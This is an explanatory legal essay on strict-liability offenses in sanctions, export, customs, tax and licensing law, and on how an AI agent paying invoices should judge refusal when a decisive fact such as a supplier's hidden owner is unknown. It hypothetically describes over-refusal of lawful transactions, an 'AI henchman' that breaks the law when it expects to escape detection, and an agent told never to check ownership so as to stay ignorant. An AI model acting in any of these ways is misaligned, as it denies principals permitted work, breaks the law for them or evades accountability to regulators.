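# Strict-Liability Regulatory Offenses and What an AI Agent Must Know Before It Refuses

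## Offenses committed without knowing it, and AI agents that refuse illegal orders

A strict-liability offense is one that a person can commit without knowing, or having any reason to know, the fact that makes the act illegal. Such offenses developed in Britain in the mid-nineteenth century and are now found in the law on food, drugs, pollution, tax, customs, sanctions and exports. AI agents, which carry out tasks on a computer as well as answer questions, have begun to do some of the buying, paying and shipping that these laws govern. Some legal scholars want agents to refuse illegal orders, even from the people they work for. An agent built that way still has to decide what to do when it cannot know the fact that would make an order illegal.

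Suppose a manufacturer gives an AI agent a payment account and the job of paying suppliers' bills. The agent receives an invoice for $18,000 of machine parts. The parts have arrived, the amount matches the order, and the supplier's name is on no sanctions list. An employee tells the agent to pay, and it does. But the supplier is owned, through two holding companies, by a man whose assets the government has frozen. Under many sanctions rules, the manufacturer has broken the law, even though nobody at the company knew the invoice was connected to him and nothing in the agent's files showed it.

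The man is the supplier's beneficial owner, meaning that he ultimately owns or controls it, whatever name is on the register. He is also a listed party, meaning that his name is on an official sanctions list. The manufacturer is the agent's principal, because the agent acts on its behalf, and also its deployer, because it put the agent to use and set its permissions.

*Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, proposed that AI agents refuse illegal orders. Agent products were still early demonstrations then. Anthropic had shown its Claude models operating a computer in October 2024, and OpenAI had released a preview of its Operator agent in January 2025. Consumers can now let an agent shop and pay through their own accounts, and businesses can let one handle their purchasing. The article foresaw agents doing ordinary chores such as ordering laboratory supplies and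 paying for software, either of which could send money to someone who should not receive it.

### The ladder of mental states

An offense's mens rea, Latin for "guilty mind", is the state of mind it requires. The Model Penal Code, a template that the American Law Institute drafted for legislatures, distinguishes between acting purposely, knowingly, recklessly and negligently. The prosecutor has less to prove at each step down that list, and least under strict liability, which requires no fault.

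| Rung | What the prosecutor must prove about the supplier's owner |
|---|---|
| Intent | The payer meant the money to reach the listed man |
| Knowledge | The payer was aware that he owned the supplier |
| Recklessness | The payer was aware of a serious, unjustified risk that he did, and paid anyway |
| Negligence | The payer was unaware of the risk, but a reasonable person would have seen it |
| None | He owned the supplier |

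The Code applies these states to each element of an offense separately, so strict liability means liability without proof of any fault as to at least one element. The manufacturer intended to pay the invoice, and a prosecutor might still have to prove that, but would not have to prove any fault as to who owned the supplier. The required mental state, if any, varies from one regime to the next, and often between the civil and criminal penalties for the same act.

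### Why punish people who did not know

The classic American justification comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Balint* (1922). Prosecutors had charged several people with selling derivatives of opium and coca leaf without the order form that a 1914 tax statute required. The indictment did not allege that the sellers knew what the substances were, and the trial court threw it out for that reason. Chief Justice Taft, writing for the Court, reinstated it. Congress, he reasoned, meant every dealer to find out "at his peril" whether the goods fell under the statute. It had weighed the injustice of punishing an innocent seller against the danger to innocent buyers, and had preferred to risk the injustice. Taft supposed that two practical points had helped Congress decide: the seller had an opportunity to find out, and knowledge is difficult to prove. He put taxpayers in the same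 position, since they too must establish the facts on which their liability depends. (No lawyer appeared for the sellers.)

Two decades later, in *United States v. Dotterweich* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court extended the idea from sellers to managers. Dotterweich ran a company that bought drugs from manufacturers, repacked them under its own label and shipped them across state lines. The jury convicted him but not the company, and the Court held that this inconsistency did not matter. The Court wrote that such a statute drops the usual requirement that the offender be aware of some wrongdoing, and places the risk on a person "otherwise innocent but standing in responsible relation to a public danger". Later courts relied on this passage, which the United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime highlights in its case database.

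In *US v Park* (1975), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the president of Acme, a supermarket chain whose warehouse had a rodent problem. Park had testified that the company assigned sanitation to particular executives and their staffs, and that he had conferred with a vice president after a warning letter from the Food and Drug Administration. The Court left room for a defense by managers who were powerless to prevent the violation. *Park* is a food and drug case and does not govern sanctions, but its reasoning gives little support to a company that defends itself by saying it had delegated payments to software.

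Among the older cases, *Lim Chin Aik v. Regina* (1962) gives the fullest answer to how much room the law should leave for people who are powerless to avoid committing an offense. It was an appeal from Singapore to the Privy Council in London, then Singapore's highest court. On May 28, 1959, a minister signed an order prohibiting Lim Chin Aik from entering Singapore, where his family lived. The ordinance provided for publishing orders against a class of people but not orders against one person, and the prosecution had no evidence that anyone had told him. A police officer searching for narcotics found him in Singapore a month later. The magistrate held that the order took effect whether or not he knew of it, and sentenced him to a fine of $1,250 or three months in prison.

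The Privy Council quashed the conviction. Lord Evershed wrote that calling something a grave social evil does not prove that the legislature wanted strict liability. A court must also ask whether strict liability would help to enforce the rule. It can help only if the defendant has "something he can do" to promote compliance, such as supervising, inspecting, improving his business methods or pressing the people he can influence. Otherwise, strict liability only leads to the conviction of "a luckless victim". Lim could hardly have inquired every day whether a minister had signed an order against him.

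That test is harder for the manufacturer to meet, because governments publish sanctions lists and a payer can search a company register or ask a supplier who owns it. *Lim Chin Aik* helps only where no practicable inquiry would have revealed the owner. Even then, it is a presumption about what a legislature intended, which clear words in a statute can displace. The older English decisions that the Privy Council reviewed were inconsistent about when ignorance of the facts was a defense. A publican who served a drunken man was guilty even though he had not noticed that the man was drunk, but one who served a constable on duty, reasonably believing him to be off duty, was not.

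The main objection to the practice is that it punishes people who did nothing wrong. The most careful examination of this objection is in the Supreme Court of Canada's *R. v. Sault Ste. Marie (City)* (1978). The city had hired a contractor to dispose of its garbage. The contractor covered the springs on the site, piled garbage to within twenty feet of a creek, and polluted the creek. A court convicted the contractor, but the lower courts disagreed over whether the city was also guilty and whether the prosecution had to prove that the city knew about the pollution.

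Justice Dickson thought the arguments against punishing without fault were stronger than the arguments for it. The arguments for it were that people take more care if they know no excuse will be accepted, and that nearly all petty violators would escape if prosecutors had to prove each one's state of mind. But nobody had shown that liability without fault makes people more careful, and a person who already takes every reasonable precaution can't reasonably do more. Innocent people who are convicted lose time, legal fees and reputation even when the fine is small. Any saving in court time is also doubtful, because judges hear evidence of diligence at sentencing anyway. Fines had also grown from $20 or $25 in the early statutes to thousands of dollars, with the possibility of prison for a second offense.

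Dickson's point about the already careful person is incomplete, because such a person can still do less of the risky business. A government that wants to cut off a sanctioned network's money may welcome that. The burden then falls on lawful customers who resemble unlawful ones.

The Court's solution was to split offenses into three categories:

- For true crimes, the prosecution must prove mens rea.
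- For offenses of strict liability, the prosecution need prove only the act. The defendant can escape by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that he took all reasonable care or reasonably believed in facts that would have made the act innocent.
- For offenses of absolute liability, that escape is closed, and a court should find such an offense only where the legislature has made its wish clear.

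The defendant must prove due diligence because usually only the defendant knows what precautions it took. A company must show that it set up a proper system to prevent the offense and took reasonable steps to make it work. The justices ordered a new trial because the city had not presented evidence of its diligence. Many writers outside Canada use "strict liability" for both of the last two categories. This broader usage makes it easier to compare countries, but an offense it covers may or may not allow a due-diligence defense.

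A speeding case that Dickson discussed shows how much the category of an offense matters. An Ontario driver had trusted his speedometer, which a police test at the roadside showed to be faulty. One court set his conviction aside because his mistake was honest and reasonable. A higher court restored it, holding that speeding was an offense of absolute liability. An agent that relies on an out-of-date ownership register is in much the same position as that driver. Even where a due diligence defense exists, a judge assesses the precautions after they have failed. *The Due Diligence Defence*, a later article on the Canadian decisions, examines this use of hindsight against businesses that had to design their systems without knowing what would happen.

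AI agents can strengthen some of these arguments and weaken others. Taft relied on the seller's opportunity to find out. An agent can search registers quickly and easily, so its deployer "can do" more, and the case for holding the deployer strictly liable gets stronger. Taft also relied on the difficulty of proving knowledge. If an agent keeps a record of every document it opened, knowledge is easier to prove, so there is less reason to dispense with that proof.

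### The proposal for law-following AI

O'Keefe and colleagues want AI agents to be loyal to their principals only within the bounds of the law. Their "law-following AI" refuses illegal orders and also refuses to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They contrast it with an "AI henchman", which breaks the law whenever doing so serves its principal and it expects to get away with it. They would build law-following into the agents' design. Earlier scholars imagined programmers translating particular statutes into code, but current models can read statutes and cases directly, look up changes, and consult a lawyer when a question is hard.

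Part of their argument comes from the ordinary law of agency. A human agent has no duty to follow an unlawful instruction and is personally liable for carrying one out. Principals have therefore always had to consider that an employee might refuse. Software that obeys every instruction removes that check, and fear of prison does not restore it. They consider their argument strongest where an agent exercises government power, because immunity doctrines often protect officials and the state from later lawsuits. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026), which record a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, support this view. The participants disagreed about whether ordinary liability would keep private companies' agents in line, but few disputed that it would restrain a government's AI agents less than its human ones.

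A manufacturer paying for machine parts is some way from that core. O'Keefe and colleagues say they are unsure when a legal requirement of this kind is justified outside high-stakes settings such as government. They also rank central criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law above "more niche areas of law", and many customs and licensing rules are niche. The article doesn't exclude sanctions, but it also doesn't settle whether an agent should refuse doubtful invoices.

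It leaves open several questions that bear on the invoice, including which laws an agent must follow and how rigorously. Obeying every law may be too burdensome. The authors doubt that an agent should refuse every action it thinks may be illegal, because people do not expect perfect compliance from one another. Lawfare reports similar doubts from the workshop. People resent automatic enforcement even of traffic laws they approve of, and a rule that officials rarely enforced can become harsh once machines apply it every time.

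An agent also needs a way to judge whether an action is likely to be illegal. If it trusts its own reading of the law, it may reach eccentric conclusions and act on them at scale. O'Keefe and colleagues find it more appealing for the agent to predict what a court would decide, without counting on bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. This is sensible when the agent has the facts and is unsure of the law. The agent paying the invoice has the opposite problem, because it knows the law and is missing facts.

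It is also unclear who breaks the law when the agent pays. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) concedes that telling an AI to follow the law is currently a bit like telling a cow to, because the law places duties on persons and an AI is not one. He would like legislatures to impose duties on agents directly. The alternative is to ask whether a human who did the same thing would have broken the law. He thinks this comparison will become harder to apply as agents come to act in ways no human could, but it works well enough for a single payment. Today, the manufacturer bears the legal exposure in the invoice case.

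Strict liability might seem to simplify the agent's task, since nobody has to decide whether software can have a guilty mind. O'Keefe and colleagues make a similar point about the offense of making false statements to obtain property. They note that an agent that never makes a false statement in such dealings complies with that law, whatever an AI can or cannot intend. They also suggest a different possible test, under which an agent commits an offense if it performs the forbidden act and a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm.

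In the hidden-owner case, the agent violated the law if only the act counts, but not under the reasonable-person test, so long as nothing in the file pointed to the listed man and no reasonable person would have looked further. Never performing the forbidden act is a workable strategy for false statements, because the agent can usually check a statement against what it has been told, but it cannot do the same with an owner whom two holding companies conceal.

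Another objection, from Hernandez Delgado (2025) in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, is that the proposal does not settle whether an agent should follow the letter of the law or its spirit. An agent that follows the letter may satisfy the wording in a way that defeats the purpose, while one that follows the spirit needs the moral and social judgment that the turn to law was supposed to avoid. Her objection also applies to hidden facts. If the applicable penalty requires knowledge, an agent that follows only the wording has a reason never to look up who owns the supplier, because a search could only turn a lawful payment into an unlawful one.

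### What the agent does not know

Neither "refuse what you know to be illegal" nor "refuse what might be illegal" is a usable instruction for an AI agent. The first covers the employee who writes that the money is for a sanctioned man, and the supplier whose own name is on the sanctions list. But it almost never applies when the decisive fact is hidden, and people who evade sanctions take care to hide it. The second applies nearly always, because an agent can rarely be certain it has traced a company's ownership to the end.

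Suppose a business pays ten thousand invoices a year, and one of them leads to an undetected listed owner. Under the first instruction, the agent pays them all, which results in one missed violation (an unlawful transaction that the agent carried out). Under the second, it may refuse nearly all of them, and every refusal but one is a wrongful refusal (the refusal of a lawful transaction). The business would soon stop using such an agent.

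An agent can do harm either by carrying out an illegal order or by refusing a lawful one. Lawfare describes a military example from the workshop's session on the law of war, in which an autonomous weapon with loose targeting standards kills civilians, while one that wrongly refuses a lawful target endangers the soldiers relying on it. An agent handling an invoice can make the same two errors, though with less serious consequences. It needs a refusal threshold, meaning a probability of violation above which it declines to act, set somewhere between bare possibility and certainty. It also needs a standard for how much checking it must do before estimating that probability.

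"Might be illegal", however, can express doubt about the facts or doubt about the law. In the invoice case, the law may clearly forbid paying a company that this man owns, but the agent lacks a relevant fact. In a different case, the agent might know that the listed man holds a minority stake and that an agreement lets him appoint some of the directors. It would then have all the facts but not know whether the rule treats such a stake as control.

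The agent can settle who owns it by checking documents and registers and asking the supplier. To settle what "control" means, the agent needs the statute, the regulator's guidance, earlier decisions or a lawyer. Lawfare repeats the original proposal's warning, however, that consulting a lawyer on every legal question would destroy much of an agent's usefulness. Predicting a court's decision, the method that O'Keefe and colleagues favor for unclear law, does little to uncover a hidden fact. By the time a court hears the case, it will probably have the ownership records, and anyone who has seen them will find its ruling easy to predict.

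A reasonable mistake about the facts is a defense in the Supreme Court of Canada's middle category of offenses. A mistake about the law is generally no excuse, and *Lim Chin Aik* is an exception only because the government had provided no way to find out what the order said. An agent that misjudges who owns a supplier may therefore leave its deployer with a defense, but one that misreads the statute probably would not.

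Many transactions raise both factual and legal doubts, and the agent should estimate them separately before combining them. Suppose it estimates a 10 percent chance that the listed man holds the minority stake, and a 50 percent chance that the stake would count as control if he does. If that is the only way the payment could be unlawful, the chance of a violation is 0.10 × 0.50, or 5 percent. A shareholder register showing that he holds nothing would reduce that chance to zero. A legal opinion that the stake counts as control would raise it only to 10 percent, because the agent still wouldn't know whether he holds the stake.

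## Finding what state of mind the rule requires

The 5 percent estimate is based on the assumption that the payment is unlawful whenever the listed man controls the supplier. That is correct for a civil penalty under US sanctions law. But under EU sanctions law, a payer who did not know who owned the supplier, and had no reasonable cause to suspect it, is not liable. An agent that doesn't check which state of mind the rule requires may therefore estimate the probability that the man controls the supplier when it needs the probability that the payer would be liable.

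So the agent, or whoever sets it up, should work out what state of mind each rule requires before judging any transaction. The first step is to break the forbidden act into elements. For the invoice, these are a payment, a company that receives it, and a listed person who owns or controls that company. The second step is to look up what the payer must have known or suspected about each element, separately for civil and criminal liability. The third is to identify the defenses and who has to prove them. The last is to check how the penalty varies with fault, since some regulators ignore the payer's state of mind when deciding whether there was a violation but consider it when setting the fine. This analysis can be done once per rule and stored, but someone has to update it when the law changes.

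| Regime | Act | Fault for civil liability | Fault for crime | Defense | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US sanctions | Dealing with a listed party's property | None | Willfulness | None for diligence, which can reduce the fine | Civil: $377,700 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years |
| UK sanctions | Making funds available to a listed party or a company it owns or controls | None | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect | None for diligence in civil cases, though it can reduce the fine | Civil: £1 million or half the funds, whichever is greater. Criminal: 7 years |
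| EU sanctions | The same | Knowledge or reasonable cause to suspect | Intent; serious negligence for some military and dual-use goods | No knowledge and no reasonable cause to suspect | Set by each member state, above EU minimums |
| US exports | Exporting without a required license | None, unless the rule itself turns on knowledge | Willfulness | Lack of knowledge, under most end-use rules | Civil: $374,474 or twice the transaction, whichever is greater. Criminal: $1 million and 20 years |
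| US customs | Importing goods by a material false statement | Negligence | Knowledge, or no reasonable cause to believe the statement | Reasonable care | Civil: the goods' domestic value. Criminal: 2 years for a false statement |
| US income tax | Understating tax | None for the tax; penalties vary | Willfulness | Reasonable cause and good faith, against the 20 percent penalty | Civil: 75 percent of the underpayment, for fraud. Criminal: 5 years for evasion |
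| UK offshore income | Failing to declare it correctly | Carelessness, for an inaccurate return | None | Reasonable care or reasonable excuse | Criminal: a fine and 6 months |
| US money transmission | Running the business without a license | None stated in the federal registration law | Knowledge of running the business, but not of the license rule | None for ignorance of the license rule | Criminal: 5 years |
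| UK prescription drugs | Supplying them without a valid prescription | Not applicable | None | Since 2012, due diligence and reasonable belief in a forged prescription | Criminal: 2 years |

### Sanctions

The Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), part of the US Treasury, can fine a company that neither knew nor had reason to know it was breaking sanctions (Paulsen, Maloney and Thibideau 2026, *Sanctions 2026*). A criminal case typically requires a willful or knowing violation. Most sanctions programs rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, and OFAC (2025) set the fixed part of that law's civil maximum at $377,700. A government shutdown kept statisticians from producing the October 2025 inflation figure, so OMB told agencies in *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026* to keep using the 2025 amounts.

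Fault matters again when OFAC decides how to respond to a violation. OFAC's *Economic Sanctions Enforcement Guidelines* (2009) list eleven factors it weighs when deciding whether to close the case, send a cautionary letter, issue a formal finding, impose a fine or refer the matter for prosecution. Before setting a fine, OFAC decides whether the case is "egregious". It gives substantial weight to four factors in that decision: willfulness or recklessness, awareness of the conduct, harm to the sanctions program, and the violator's characteristics, such as its size and experience. It puts particular emphasis on the first two.

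This decision, and whether the company reported itself, fix the starting point for the fine. Take the $18,000 invoice, with the 2009 schedule and the current statutory maximum:

| | Company reported itself | OFAC found out another way |
|---|---|---|
| Not egregious | $9,000 (half the payment) | $25,000 (the scheduled amount for payments of $10,000 to $25,000) |
| Egregious | $188,850 (half the maximum) | $377,700 (the maximum) |

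A finding that the violation was egregious multiplies the starting fine by about 15 if the company did not report itself and by about 21 if it did. OFAC then adjusts the figure. It generally takes off up to 25 percent for a first violation, which could bring the $25,000 down to $18,750, and 25 to 40 percent for substantial cooperation by a company that did not report itself. In its guidelines, OFAC anticipates that most cases will not be egregious, so for a careful manufacturer, strict liability would probably mean a fine about the size of the invoice, or only a letter.

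OFAC wrote these factors with human staff in mind, and some of them fit an AI agent awkwardly. When it assesses a company's awareness, it concentrates on supervisors, managers and senior officers, and an agent is none of these. But it also considers what the company should have known from "all readily available information" with reasonable diligence, and an agent may make a great deal of information readily available. (Whose knowledge counts when an agent has read a document and no employee has is a separate problem, which a later section takes up.)

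More important for a deployer, OFAC also considers whether a company that lacked actual knowledge had arranged its business to keep itself ignorant, or had arranged it for legitimate reasons that happened to make knowledge difficult. A manufacturer that tells its agent never to look up who owns a supplier would have trouble claiming a legitimate reason. When OFAC consulted on the guidelines, one commenter asked it to drop "reason to know". OFAC refused because dropping it would invite willful blindness. It also refused to promise that it would never hold a company with a reasonable compliance program responsible for "rogue employees", and deployers can expect a similar answer about rogue agents.

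Some of the other factors help the manufacturer. OFAC considers the quality of the manufacturer's compliance program and the number of violations relative to its total volume of transactions, so one bad payment in ten thousand looks better than one in twenty. OFAC may also be lenient about a payment made immediately after the government listed the owner.

As first enacted, the UK's *Policing and Crime Act 2017* let the Treasury fine a person for breaching sanctions only if that person "knew, or had reasonable cause to suspect" the breach. Parliament removed this condition with effect from June 15, 2022. The sanctions regulations still contain the words about knowledge and suspicion, but officials must now ignore them when deciding whether to impose a civil penalty. *Financial sanctions enforcement and monetary penalties guidance*, from the Treasury's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation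 (OFSI), confirms that the change does not affect criminal cases, so those words still apply in a prosecution.

Binns (2025), in *Sanctions 2025*, argues that "strict liability" is not an entirely accurate name for the British system, partly because criminal liability remains as it was. On the civil side, the rule against circumventing sanctions is an exception because, even after the 2022 change, it covers only people who take part intentionally. And although Parliament removed the fault requirement for companies, OFSI can fine a director or manager personally for a company's breach only if that person consented to it, connived at it or neglected a duty.

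Two penalties from 2026 show the effect of the change. In March, OFSI fined Apple's Irish subsidiary £390,000. Duane Morris' *Irish subsidiary of Apple fined £390,000 by OFSI* reports that the subsidiary sent two payments, totaling £635,618.75, in June and July 2022 to Okko, a company wholly owned by a listed party. OFSI penalized the subsidiary both for instructing its bank to pay and for failing to cancel the instructions. In May, OFSI fined a bank over two payments involving a company that a listed party had recently acquired. WilmerHale's *A New Era of Enforcement in UK Sanctions* (2026) reports that OFSI found no evidence of intent, knowledge or actual suspicion in either case. OFSI did not penalize earlier payments to the same company because they predated the no-fault rule.

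The bank had screened the company before processing the payments but received no alert because, according to WilmerHale, its outside vendor's data did not include who owned the company. This is close to the invoice case, except that a bank made the mistake instead of an agent. OFSI would probably have tolerated the first payment on its own, since the bank processed it on the day the government listed the owner. A second payment a month later made the lapse harder to excuse. If a payment has yet to go out, a clean result from the day someone approved the supplier or the day the agent scheduled the payment is not enough.

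OFSI found no *actual* suspicion, but the bank may still have been at fault. A reasonable person might have had cause to suspect, and relying on data without ownership information could be negligent. Since 2022, OFSI has not had to decide whether a bank was at fault before fining it.

The amount still depends on fault. Reed Smith's *Carrot over the stick* sets out the four levels of seriousness that OFSI adopted in February 2026. A low-level breach usually brings a private warning, and a moderate one brings publicity without a fine. At the two higher levels, the starting fine is a share of the statutory maximum, and the most serious cases may go to prosecutors. Thomson (2026), in *New and updated enforcement framework*, announced a plan to double that maximum to the greater of £2 million or the full value of the breach. The change requires legislation.

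Accidental breaches draw fines. Bank of Scotland paid £160,000 in January 2026 for processing 24 payments, worth a little over £77,000, to and from the account of a man on the sanctions list. The breach happened partly because the list and his passport spelled his name differently, according to Thomson Reuters Regulatory Intelligence's *UK Financial Sanctions Compliance And Enforcement Update* (2026). The fine would have been £320,000 if the bank's parent had not reported the payments promptly.

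The European Union makes liability for sanctions violations depend on fault. Under its main asset-freeze regulation on Russia, people are not liable in any way for actions that they did not know, and had no reasonable cause to suspect, would infringe the sanctions. In 2024 the Council of the EU explained that operators cannot rely on this protection if they failed to carry out simple checks. The clause therefore protects payers only if they checked and found nothing.

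Directive 2024/1226 sets minimum rules for criminal law in the member states, which must make intentional violations a crime. For trade in military and dual-use goods (civilian products that also have military uses), serious negligence is enough. Member states may exempt dealings worth less than €10,000, but that exemption would not cover an $18,000 invoice. The maximum fine for a company that intentionally makes funds available to a listed party must be at least 5 percent of its worldwide turnover or €40 million.

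A multinational manufacturer may fall under all three systems at once. If its agent checks the supplier properly and finds nothing, paying the hidden owner still breaks the American and British civil rules. But the payment creates no liability under the European clause, and it is not a crime under any of the three systems.

### Exports and customs

Export rules mix no-fault and fault-based requirements, sometimes within a single sale. In *Iran Air v. Kugelman* (1993), the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that the Commerce Department could impose civil penalties for export violations without proving that the exporter knew of them. Congress has since replaced the statute, but the Department still treats civil liability as strict. A prison sentence requires willfulness, as it does under sanctions law.

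Many restrictions on end use are different because the exporter's knowledge is part of what makes the shipment unlawful. A company may ship certain ordinary products to certain countries without a license unless it knows that the buyer intends them for, say, a military use or a missile program. An exporter without that knowledge, as the regulations define it, needs no license and violates nothing by shipping, unless the Commerce Department has notified it that a license is required.

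Suppose an agent is about to ship a milling machine. It estimates a 3 percent chance that the buyer is on the Department's Entity List under another name, and a 3 percent chance that the buyer will make missile parts with the machine. An Entity List license requirement applies whether or not the exporter recognizes the buyer, so there is a 3 percent chance that the shipment violates the civil rule. A 3 percent suspicion about missile parts, after proper checks, is probably not knowledge, so the shipment probably violates nothing on that ground, even if the suspicion turns out to be right. An agent that treated the two risks as the same reason to refuse would be enforcing a stricter missile-parts rule than the one Congress and the Department wrote.

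Customs law distinguishes more levels of fault. Section 1592 of Title 19 of the U.S. Code forbids importing goods by means of a material false statement or omission, and sets a maximum penalty for each level. Suppose an importer declares goods worth $100,000 that would sell for $130,000 in the United States. Its supplier lied about where they were made, so the importer underpays the duty by $10,000.

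| Importer's fault | Maximum penalty | Who must prove what in court |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | The importer must show that it was not negligent |
| Negligence | $20,000 (twice the lost duty) | The government proves the false statement; the importer must disprove negligence |
| Gross negligence | $40,000 (four times the lost duty) | The government proves everything |
| Fraud | $130,000 (the goods' domestic value) | The government proves everything, by clear and convincing evidence |

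For negligence, this rule resembles the Supreme Court of Canada's middle category of offenses, in which the defendant must prove reasonable care. Clerical errors and mistakes of fact are not violations unless they are part of a pattern of negligent conduct.

In every row of the table, the importer also owes the $10,000. The government can collect unpaid duty resulting from a violation even if it seeks no penalty, and it has other procedures for correcting an innocent underpayment. This no-fault obligation has little bearing on whether an agent should refuse, because the mistake can be fixed later. If an agent files a declaration in good faith and then learns that the origin was wrong, the importer can correct the entry and pay the difference, whereas no one can reverse a payment to a sanctioned person who has already spent it.

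### Tax and licensing

Ignorance of the law is an unusually strong defense in American criminal tax cases. John Cheek, an airline pilot, stopped filing federal income tax returns after attending meetings of a group that believed the income tax system was unconstitutional. He testified that he sincerely believed his wages were not income. The judge told the jury that an honest belief was no defense unless it was also reasonable. In *Cheek v. United States* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this instruction was wrong. Tax crimes require willfulness, meaning the voluntary, intentional violation of a known legal duty, and a person who sincerely misunderstands the duty does not know it, even if the misunderstanding is unreasonable. The Court did not extend this defense to Cheek's view that the tax was unconstitutional, because that view showed he knew the law and disagreed with it. A second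 jury convicted him.

*Cheek* is an exception to the general rule that a mistake about the law is no excuse, but it applies only to criminal liability. The taxpayer still owes the tax. Negligence or a large understatement may also lead to a 20 percent civil penalty, unless the taxpayer had reasonable cause and acted in good faith.

For some offshore income, Britain requires less fault for a crime than for a civil penalty. Since the 2017–18 tax year, a person who fails to declare certain foreign income or gains, or declares them inaccurately, can commit a crime without intending to evade tax if more than £25,000 of tax is at stake in a year. A taxpayer who filed an inaccurate return has a defense if they prove reasonable care, as does one who filed nothing and proves a reasonable excuse. The ordinary civil penalty for an inaccurate return requires at least carelessness. An agent that assumed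 crimes always require more fault than civil penalties would misread these rules.

Licensing offenses often raise the question of whether ignorance of the law is a defense. Section 1960 of Title 18 makes it a crime to knowingly run an unlicensed money transmitting business. Under the provision on state licenses, a person must know that they are running the business, but not that the state requires a license for it. A deployer that has its agent collect money from some customers and forward it to others could therefore commit this offense without suspecting that it needed a license. Checking whether a license is required takes one legal question before the agent starts work, and repeating the check at each transfer would be pointless.

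Prosecutors can enforce such an offense more narrowly than it is written. In April 2025 the Justice Department told them not to bring these charges in digital asset cases unless the defendant knew of the licensing requirement and violated it willfully. The statute did not change, and another administration could withdraw the instruction. An agent that predicts enforcement will therefore reach a different answer from one that predicts how a court would read the statute.

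*Pharmaceutical Society of Great Britain v. Storkwain* (1986) is the hardest case for anyone who thinks diligence should be enough. A pharmacist supplied controlled drugs on forged prescriptions that looked like a doctor's. Nobody alleged that the pharmacist had been dishonest or careless, but the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still held the pharmacy guilty. Lord Goff noted that Parliament had expressly required a guilty mind for some other offenses under the same Act but not for this one, and he inferred that the omission was deliberate.

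The government later changed the rule. Under the Human Medicines Regulations 2012, a pharmacist who exercises all due diligence and believes on reasonable grounds that a forged prescription is genuine does not commit the offense. An agent that relied on *Storkwain* alone would therefore misstate the current law for pharmacists. But the case still shows how a court may read a statute that requires fault in one section and omits it in the next, and an agent can look for the same pattern when classifying an unfamiliar rule.

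### The American order against strict-liability crimes

In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, on crimes that agencies create by regulation. It described strict-liability offenses as generally disfavored and directed that prosecution focus on people who knew what the regulation required and chose to break it. It gave agencies until May 2026 to list every criminal offense in their regulations, with the penalties and the state of mind each requires. It also told them to consider adopting a default state of mind for regulations that mention none.

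Agencies first addressed the part of the order with the shortest deadline, which concerned when to refer a case to prosecutors. In the summer of 2025, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Department of Health and Human Services, among others, published the factors they would consider. These include the harm done, what the person stood to gain, whether the person had specialized knowledge or a license in the field, and whether there is evidence that the person was aware the conduct was unlawful.

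The order does little for the manufacturer. It does not apply to the enforcement of laws related to national security or defense, which include most sanctions and export controls. It also concerns crimes, while the strict liability in the invoice case is civil. A president also cannot remove an offense that Congress wrote into a statute. The order's lists may be the most useful part for AI agents, because they would give the official position on what state of mind each regulatory crime requires, which a deployer must otherwise work out for itself.

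### Whether an agent should refuse under a no-fault rule

If the rule turns out to require no fault, one view is that the agent should treat it like any other law. AI companies' instructions to their models tend to support this view. O'Keefe and colleagues cite OpenAI's February 2025 specification for its models, which requires them to comply with applicable laws and not to take illegal actions directly, with no exception for acts that are illegal only because of a hidden fact. The argument for this view is that the listed man gets the same $18,000 whatever the payer believed, and legislatures that dropped the fault requirement did so because they cared about where the money went.

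A fault-based rule gives the agent a point at which to stop, but a no-fault rule does not. Under the EU clause, an agent that finds reasonable cause to suspect the supplier's owner should not pay, and an agent that has checked properly and found none may. Under the American civil rule, whether the payment is lawful depends on a fact the agent doesn't have, and the statute sets no level of suspicion at which the agent must refuse. "Treat it like any law" therefore means that the agent must take the rule into account, but doesn't establish when it should refuse.

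O'Keefe and colleagues also raise the possibility of a separate criminal code for AI agents, with the mental elements removed or replaced by objective substitutes. Removing them without replacing them would be a mistake for the rules in this section. The end-use restrictions on exports would then forbid an agent to make sales that a human exporter could lawfully make, and the agent would have to refuse customers whom the restrictions were never intended to exclude. Objective substitutes, such as whether the file contained a warning sign, would avoid this problem.

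On a second view, the agent should refuse only where a human doing the same job would be at fault. The advantage is that the agent can meet this standard by checking with reasonable care and acting on what it finds. The standard would have let the pharmacist in *Storkwain* dispense the drugs. The deployer could still be fined, as Apple's subsidiary was, but it can set a stricter threshold at its own expense if it wants to reduce that risk.

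The comparison with a human, however, has to account for what the agent knows and can do. Suppose the agent matches a name in a Cypriot filing with a differently spelled name in a Russian one, and concludes that the listed man almost certainly owns the supplier. No accounts clerk would have found this, so no clerk would have been at fault for paying, but the agent should still refuse. The version of the test that O'Keefe and colleagues suggest covers this case because it compares the agent with a reasonable person who has the same information and abilities. They also cite the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin's principle that substituting an AI agent for a human one should not reduce a person's duty of care.

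The remaining view is that the deployer's compliance system and the regulator should handle no-fault rules, and that the agent should pay whatever the system clears. There are good reasons for this view. The compliance department has the screening software and the lawyers. Under OFAC's guidelines, the fine already depends on how careful the company was. A general-purpose agent that second-guesses every cleared payment would duplicate this work badly.

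But the agent may have information that the compliance system lacks. Suppose the supplier passes screening, but an email in the agent's file, which the screening software doesn't check, refers to the listed man as "our owner". An agent instructed to rely on the software would pay the supplier, and the company would have paid despite a warning sign in its own records. OFAC gives the most weight to recklessness and awareness when it decides whether a case is egregious, so the instruction meant to keep the agent out of compliance decisions could raise the starting fine from $25,000 to $377,700.

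When the hidden fact leaves no trace, the agent pays under all of these views, unless it refuses nearly everyone. The views also agree when the agent has strong evidence, except that the last would have it defer to a system that lacks the evidence. They disagree mainly over cases in between, such as a supplier with a holding company in a country that publishes no shareholder records. A careful clerk might pay that supplier, while an agent that counted every small chance of a civil violation might not.

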